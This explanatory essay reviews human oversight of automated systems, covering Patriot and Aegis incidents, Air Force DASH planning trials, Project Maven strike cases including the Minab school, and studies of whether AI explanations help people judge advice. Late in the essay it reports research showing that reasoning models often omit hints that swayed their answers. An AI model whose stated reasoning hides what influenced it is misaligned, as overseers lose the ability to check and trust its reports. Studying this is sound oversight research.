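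John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, led the Army's study of the human side of the incidents. He traced the incidents to two decisions the Army had made long before the war. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what was left for the operators to do. The Army had then trained operators in fixed drills, as if the remaining job were simple, and moved them on before they could become experts. Tests in the 1990s had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training did not reflect this. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley was pessimistic about how much had changed.

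Crews can also make mistakes by disregarding correct information from their systems, so simply trusting the systems less is not the solution. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them. They would have done better to believe the display. Both the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews needed to judge within a minute or so whether their system was right, and neither had practised this enough.

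### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained twenty years earlier why operators so often lack that practice. Her short 1983 paper about industrial plants, "Ironies of Automation", starts from the designer's view that human operators are unreliable and should do as little as possible. A designer who acts on this view automates whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

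Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use, so even an experienced operator may lose it after years of monitoring. (Researchers have since measured similar losses among doctors.) Yet operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. They also learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Monitoring is difficult too. Vigilance experiments from the 1940s onwards had shown that people cannot keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

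Bainbridge called it an impossible task to supervise a computer that decides faster than a person can, using more information than a person can hold in mind. The operator cannot check its decisions by working them out again, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, so it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

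She suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or simulator training where that is impractical, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Patriot fits most of Bainbridge's argument. Its crews spent long stretches watching a screen on which little happened, then had a minute to overrule a computer. The part about losing old skills fits less well, because the Army had never properly taught crews to sort tracks by hand. That makes the Patriot case more hopeful than the general argument, since misclassified tracks were a known fault that instructors could have put into every exercise.

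### The DASH experiments

The Patriot crews had to judge a classification, but newer military systems give people an entire plan to judge. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials near Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software companies built planning tools and military staff tried them.

The second trial, DASH 2, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Six industry teams and one military team watched crews do the job unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help them. The organisers then compared crews with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions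 to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, which are sequences of moves to achieve a commander's aim. American, British and Canadian personnel took part. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. The main figures for DASH 3 come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. The figures for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude's interview in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

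| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | about 16 minutes | about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: number of options | 3 | 10 |
| DASH 3: time to produce options | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The 97% was the best tool's score, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their usual work. Most were trained in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about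 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot parts of it, while the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is between software with well-prepared data and people working on unfamiliar problems. It is still somewhat relevant, since staff in real wars also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. It does not show that the software would beat an experienced team at its normal job.

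Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or invented outputs, in DASH 3. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Claude gave The War Zone an example from DASH 2, in which software might match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. Such a plan looks complete, and only someone who considers both the sensor and the weather will see the flaw. DASH 3 was a poor test of whether the tools had stopped making such mistakes. Henley reports that its simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

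All these figures measure the quality of proposals, not whether officers caught the bad ones, although the Air Force's case for the tools assumes that a person will make the final decision. An officer who approved all 100 proposals from a tool would let through 3 bad plans if the tool were right 97% of the time, and 30 if it were right 70% of the time, the validity that one DASH 2 algorithm reached before a correction. To find out how many bad plans an officer would stop, the organisers would have to mix plans with known flaws into the good ones and count how many of the flawed plans were approved. Researchers collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the published accounts include no such count.

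The 48% also doesn't measure how well people would check plans. Recognising a bad plan can be easier than devising a good one. An officer may see at once that an aircraft lacks the fuel for a route, even if that officer could not have planned the route in 19 minutes. But a rare, well-hidden mistake in an otherwise good plan is hard to catch, and people get little practice at finding such mistakes when a tool is right 97% of the time.

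Participants came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Using them as drafts is sensible if there is time to work on the other 20%. Nobody reported whether participants trusted the better tools more, as they would if their trust were calibrated. People can also trust a tool too little to find out whether it helps. The War Zone mentions an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which a pilot, convinced that the tool would endanger him, switched it off before it could help.

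### Project Maven

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI project, is already in use in war. It began in April 2017 as an attempt to find objects automatically in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes.

Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the early software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong. By 2022, US staff supporting Ukraine were using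 Maven to help them pass on as many as 267 possible targets in a day. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm several times in quick succession.

The officer may have been looking at easy, correct detections, so repeated acceptance doesn't prove automation bias. But the known accuracy figures give reason to worry. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and the software has changed a great deal since, but they show how much the right level of trust could vary with the weather.

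A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the algorithm correctly found a vehicle but people misjudged who was in it, a judgement they have to make more often when detection is faster.

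### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's article, which Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published jointly with the news site The Intercept in November 2026, asks whether Maven made strikes more accurate. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

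| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect an increase in deaths per strike from about 0.39 to 0.52. These numbers are small enough that one or two very deadly strikes could shift them.

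The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the rest of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began months before Maven arrived, and the "before" period includes part of it.

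If the troops in Somalia disconnected the software at first, as Manson reports, some of the later strikes cannot have depended on it. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that information about which strikes did is classified, and concedes that this secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. The article's main conclusion is narrower and better supported. It finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduces civilian harm or makes targeting more accurate.

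The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the article's reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, had disputed casualty reports years earlier. In 2020 it said it was assessing Airwars' allegations, and it acknowledged a strike at Jilib but not the two civilian injuries Airwars had recorded.

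The military itself may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said algorithms had helped find that night's targets. When reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked about AI's part in the death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Without records of what the software recommended and what happened next, nobody can work out how often people wrongly followed it, and its users get no feedback on outcomes to learn from.

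### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168.

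The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the US had carried out the strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The head of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to wait until after the November elections. AI's part in the strike has therefore not been officially established, and most of what is known comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists.

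They agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but US records still listed it as military. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of US reporting.

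Accounts differ on the software's role. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said the mistake was human. The base would have been on a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and people would have reviewed it again a day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, since an internet search could have found it. By September, officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

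These accounts can both be true. People left the wrong label in the database, the software passed it on, and staff may have taken the recommendation as a sign that something had checked it. If so, their trust was not specific, in Lee and See's terms, because they relied on the system for a function it did not perform. A third account is harder to reconcile with these. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform issued alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If staff expected a warning that never came, the remedy is to build one or teach people that it does not exist, but another warning may do little good if officials overrode the ones they received.

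The military has mostly chosen to add warnings. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system still cannot correct the official databases. The changes should catch some outdated entries, but they also give staff a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound. It therefore matters a great deal how often the new checks miss something, which the military has not disclosed.

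### Time to review, and the rule on human judgement

How long a Patriot crew has to decide depends on the enemy. At Minab, the target was a building that had stood in the same place for years, so any shortage of time came from the number of targets and the speed of the campaign. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

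When AI proposes targets faster, the military needs either more reviewers or shorter reviews. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 267 targets in a day, the record for the Ukraine operation, would take about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. The head of the agency that runs Maven has said the system can support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and has praised a team of 20 for outperforming the 2,000 people who did the work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado.

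Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members, and who felt they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a name or a location, but not to look for evidence the system has left out, which was the evidence that mattered at Minab. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control.

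Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also calls for training, realistic testing, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

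Patriot and Maven are both largely exempt from the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend a site against sudden or massed attack under human supervision, which describes a Patriot battery in automatic mode. It also exempts weapons that strike only targets an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked those targets. An officer who accepts Maven's suggestions one after another is still selecting targets in this sense, and the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. Bot Mutiny reports that the autonomous weapons treaty countries were discussing at the United Nations in November 2026 would not cover Maven either, because the UN's definition applies only to a single system that both selects a target and strikes it.

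## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge AI advice

An officer who receives a target recommendation from software may see few of the reasons for it. One obvious remedy is to show them. If the officer knew that a building was listed because of an old database entry, they would at least know what to check. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to users, is based largely on the hope that explanations will help people judge those outputs.

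Early AI programs were easy to explain. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, worked from several hundred hand-written rules and could print the ones it had used, so a doctor could read how it had actually reached its recommendation. A modern neural network instead turns an image or a text into an answer through millions or billions of numerical weights, so an explanation has to come from a further calculation or from text that the system generates about itself.

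In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced a programme called Explainable AI to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its test problems involved intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of an algorithm's findings to report.

An experiment published the same year by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin suggested that explanations could help. They deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions, and 3 trusted it after also seeing which parts of each picture it had used. But these students had technical training, and they were judging a whole model, with the same flaw appearing in one explanation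 after another. A doctor or an officer has to judge one output at a time, usually from a system that is right more often than not.

### What each kind of explanation can reveal

Suppose an AI reports that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Its designers could explain that output in several ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor sees | An error it can reveal | An error it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
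| Feature highlighting | A heatmap over the areas that most affected the answer | The AI used the bones instead of the lungs | The AI used the right patch of lung and misread it |
| Examples | Similar past X-rays with their diagnoses | The "similar" patients look nothing like this one | The past diagnoses were themselves wrong |
| Rules | "Pneumonia is likely if the patient is over 80" | The rule makes no medical sense | A sensible rule fails for this patient |
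| Written reasons | A paragraph about cloudy areas and fever | The patient has no fever | Something the paragraph leaves out produced the answer |

LIME, the highlighting method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, estimates which words most affect a classifier's output. To explain why a classifier labeled a review positive, it deletes words at random and runs the classifier on many altered versions. It doesn't check whether the review really is positive. If the classifier labels a sarcastic review positive because of the word "wonderful", LIME will highlight that word, just as it would in a sincere review that the classifier had labeled correctly.

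Rules and charts can also describe a whole model. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients in the hospital data did die less often, because doctors gave them more intensive care. Medical experts could spot the problem because the model's form let them see the effect of asthma across all patients. This is a strong argument for giving developers explanations, but it does not show whether explanations help someone judge a single piece of advice.

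Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely it reflects the computation that produced the output, plausibility is how coherent and understandable it seems to people, and utility is whether it helps them achieve their goals. An explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful or useful.

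### When the AI is no better than the person

By 2020 many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score.

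A little algebra shows why. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts a share A of its right advice and a share B of its wrong advice. The person's accuracy is then:

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − B)

If an explanation raises people's acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, where p is the share of the AI's advice that is correct. A 10-point rise in acceptance therefore adds 7.4 points of accuracy if the AI is right 87% of the time, but nothing if it is right half the time. Accuracy can thus improve even though people have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

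Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question and could earn bonuses for accuracy.

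One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and further groups also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT. Some groups saw only the AI's answer explained, and others saw its second choice explained as well.

The AI's help improved accuracy on all three tasks, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence alone, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer had no overall benefit because it made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

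The researchers then tested adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and for only one when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Replacing software-generated explanations with ones written by a person made no significant difference either.

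The confidence score may have left explanations little to add. In each set of reviews, the AI made 8 mistakes, and 7 of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so people could focus on the reviews with the most mistakes by using the confidence score alone.

### Written reasons from language models

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the older results mostly still apply, even though large language models have made explanations far more fluent. In the first, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars on a German website were overpriced. A language model that had examined the photographs and specifications gave them advice, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw the model's written reasons.

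| | Without written reasons | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Written reasons raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which matches the formula (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.95). Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The researchers found no sign that participants had become better at spotting its mistakes. Every group scored between 62% and 67%, lower than the AI would have scored alone. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases and were correct in fewer than a third of them.

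Some participants also saw the model's outputs based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, even though the experimenters had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. This was not unreasonable, since agreement between two sources is often informative outside the laboratory. However, these participants did not treat disagreement as a reason to doubt the advice.

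Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively a language model's reasons were written. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course, or whether people earned more than a set amount. They saw the model's prediction either alone or with reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was much the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. Explanations in general increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extreme persuasion slowed people down and did not increase reliance further, perhaps because they recognised the attempt to persuade them.

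### Confidence scores compared with explanations

Many AI systems can report a confidence score, which is easier to produce than an explanation and quicker to read. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested both on the same task. Participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

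In the first experiment, with 72 people, the AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Half the participants saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar individuals. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score chose its answer more often than those who didn't, but the two groups differed little at lower levels. People who didn't see the score chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level. The score therefore helped people calibrate their trust in the AI from case to case.

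However, accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the AI even where it was least confident, so knowing that it might well be wrong was of little use to them.

The second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart of how much each fact about the person had pushed the prediction up or down. The bars showed Shapley values, which average a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a positive score means high income. The score is −2 with no facts, −0.5 with only the fact that the person is married, −1 with only the fact that they are a manager, and +1 with both. Being married adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its bar is 1.75. Being a manager adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its bar is 1.25. The bars and the starting score add up to the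 final score of +1.

A reader could therefore estimate the AI's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means the model is close to undecided. Participants apparently didn't do this, because they chose the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, as did people who had no extra information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants only checked whether the longest bars made sense. For example, being married is a sensible reason to predict a higher income, but it appeared in both confident and unconfident predictions.

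Only nine people saw these charts, and the two comparison groups had nine each. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is much weaker evidence against explanations than Bansal and colleagues' study. Its result about confidence scores, which were tested on more people, is more useful.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

We may learn little about doctors from studies of online workers judging beer reviews. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

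Each clinician was meant to diagnose two patients unaided and six with an AI's estimates. For three of the six, the estimates came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas each model had used. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when unaided.

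| AI estimates shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this could have been chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heatmaps may have prevented well over half of the harm or none of it, but very probably not all of it.

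The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The model's flaw was visible because it had highlighted the patient's bones, whose density reveals age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. This study suggests that such a review is a poor safeguard against a biased model.

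The students in the husky experiment caught a very similar flaw. They knew how classifiers go wrong, and their only job was to decide whether to trust this one. The clinicians had patients to diagnose, and may have used the heatmap to look for disease rather than to judge the software.

### Why explanations raise acceptance

People often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' survey fits this account. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although the two groups were about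 equally accurate.

People also tend to like explanations most when they have little need for them. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces found the AI's support useful especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their performance. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren, Sun and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants rated written explanations as helpful particularly when the AI was right or highly confident. Developers who judge explanations by user ratings could easily choose ones that have little effect on users' performance.

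A second problem is that an explanation may not reflect how the AI reached its output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced many of a network's learned weights with random numbers and found that some popular highlighting methods still produced much the same picture. Such a picture can convincingly outline the object in a photograph but reveal almost nothing about what the network learned. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations had no connection with the model. The researchers based the arguments for correct answers on a preparation book and wrote the ones for wrong answers themselves.

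The same question applies to language models, many of which now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that the model had disclosed what influenced its answer.

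Planted hints are artificial, and models' explanations seem to be unfaithful less often on ordinary questions. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again. A model that consistently answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, cannot be getting its answers from those arguments. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, contradicted itself in roughly this way on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also argued in 2025 that written steps are more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without them, because the model then has to rely partly on those steps to reach its answer. All these models are old by late 2026, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

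Researchers are still working out how to measure faithfulness, meaning whether a model's stated reasons describe how it reached its answer. In one kind of test, they edit the written steps and check whether the answer changes. In another, they remove the relevant knowledge from the model's weights. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether such measures are reliable for step-by-step reasoning. Until researchers settle how to measure faithfulness, a doctor should treat a model's reasons as an argument about the patient to check against the scan and the notes, and should not assume that they describe what the model did.

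But more faithful explanations would not be enough. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study correctly showed the bias, and the clinicians still made more mistakes. To use an explanation, people have to understand what it shows and know enough about the subject to recognise when something is wrong. People who lack that knowledge have good reason to consult the AI, but they have no good way to check it. The operators Bainbridge described had the same problem with the computers they supervised.

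Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews support this account. Most of the reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for people. When the AI was wrong on these reviews, people who saw the words behind its answer highlighted were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The beer reviews and LSAT questions that the AI got wrong were less consistently easy for people, and explanations did harm on those tasks. Bansal and colleagues offer this difference only as a possible reason, since the tasks also differed in other ways. Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Only about 5% of those who saw explanations mentioned doing so when describing how they had worked.

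If this is right, the useful explanations will be those that give people something they can check themselves, preferably with little effort. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance, while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that they helped visitors to an art festival judge whether mushrooms were safe to pick. Two melanoma studies tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning, and both measured accuracy as the average of the rates for detecting melanomas and for clearing harmless moles. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from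 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations produced no significant further gain among 116 participants. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for written explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the others each received one of three kinds of help from OpenAI's GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step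 reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that advantage may come from the model being more accurate. GPT-4 got 80% of cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, but this excluded the cases where the AI's help had made the most difference.

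Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in part. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no reasoning. The reasoning mostly led them to accept correct advice more often. When the model gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, radiologists accepted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of five looks complete. The format of an explanation therefore matters a good deal, and step-by-step reasoning at least avoided the rise in over-reliance found in other experiments. The step-by-step version included only four wrong diagnoses, so showing more than that would require a larger study.

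Another approach is to tell people in advance where an AI fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the British public 15 predictions from a skin-cancer model, each with a heatmap and scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable the prediction was. Beforehand, different groups had seen no examples, confident examples, unconfident ones or both. A further group also learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

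Compared with seeing no examples, learning about these limits changed how people rated individual predictions, but not consistently across measures. It did not reliably change their overall trust in the system. The particular 15 cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The experiment measured ratings of trust and estimates of accuracy, so it cannot show whether a warning would lead people to reject more wrong predictions.

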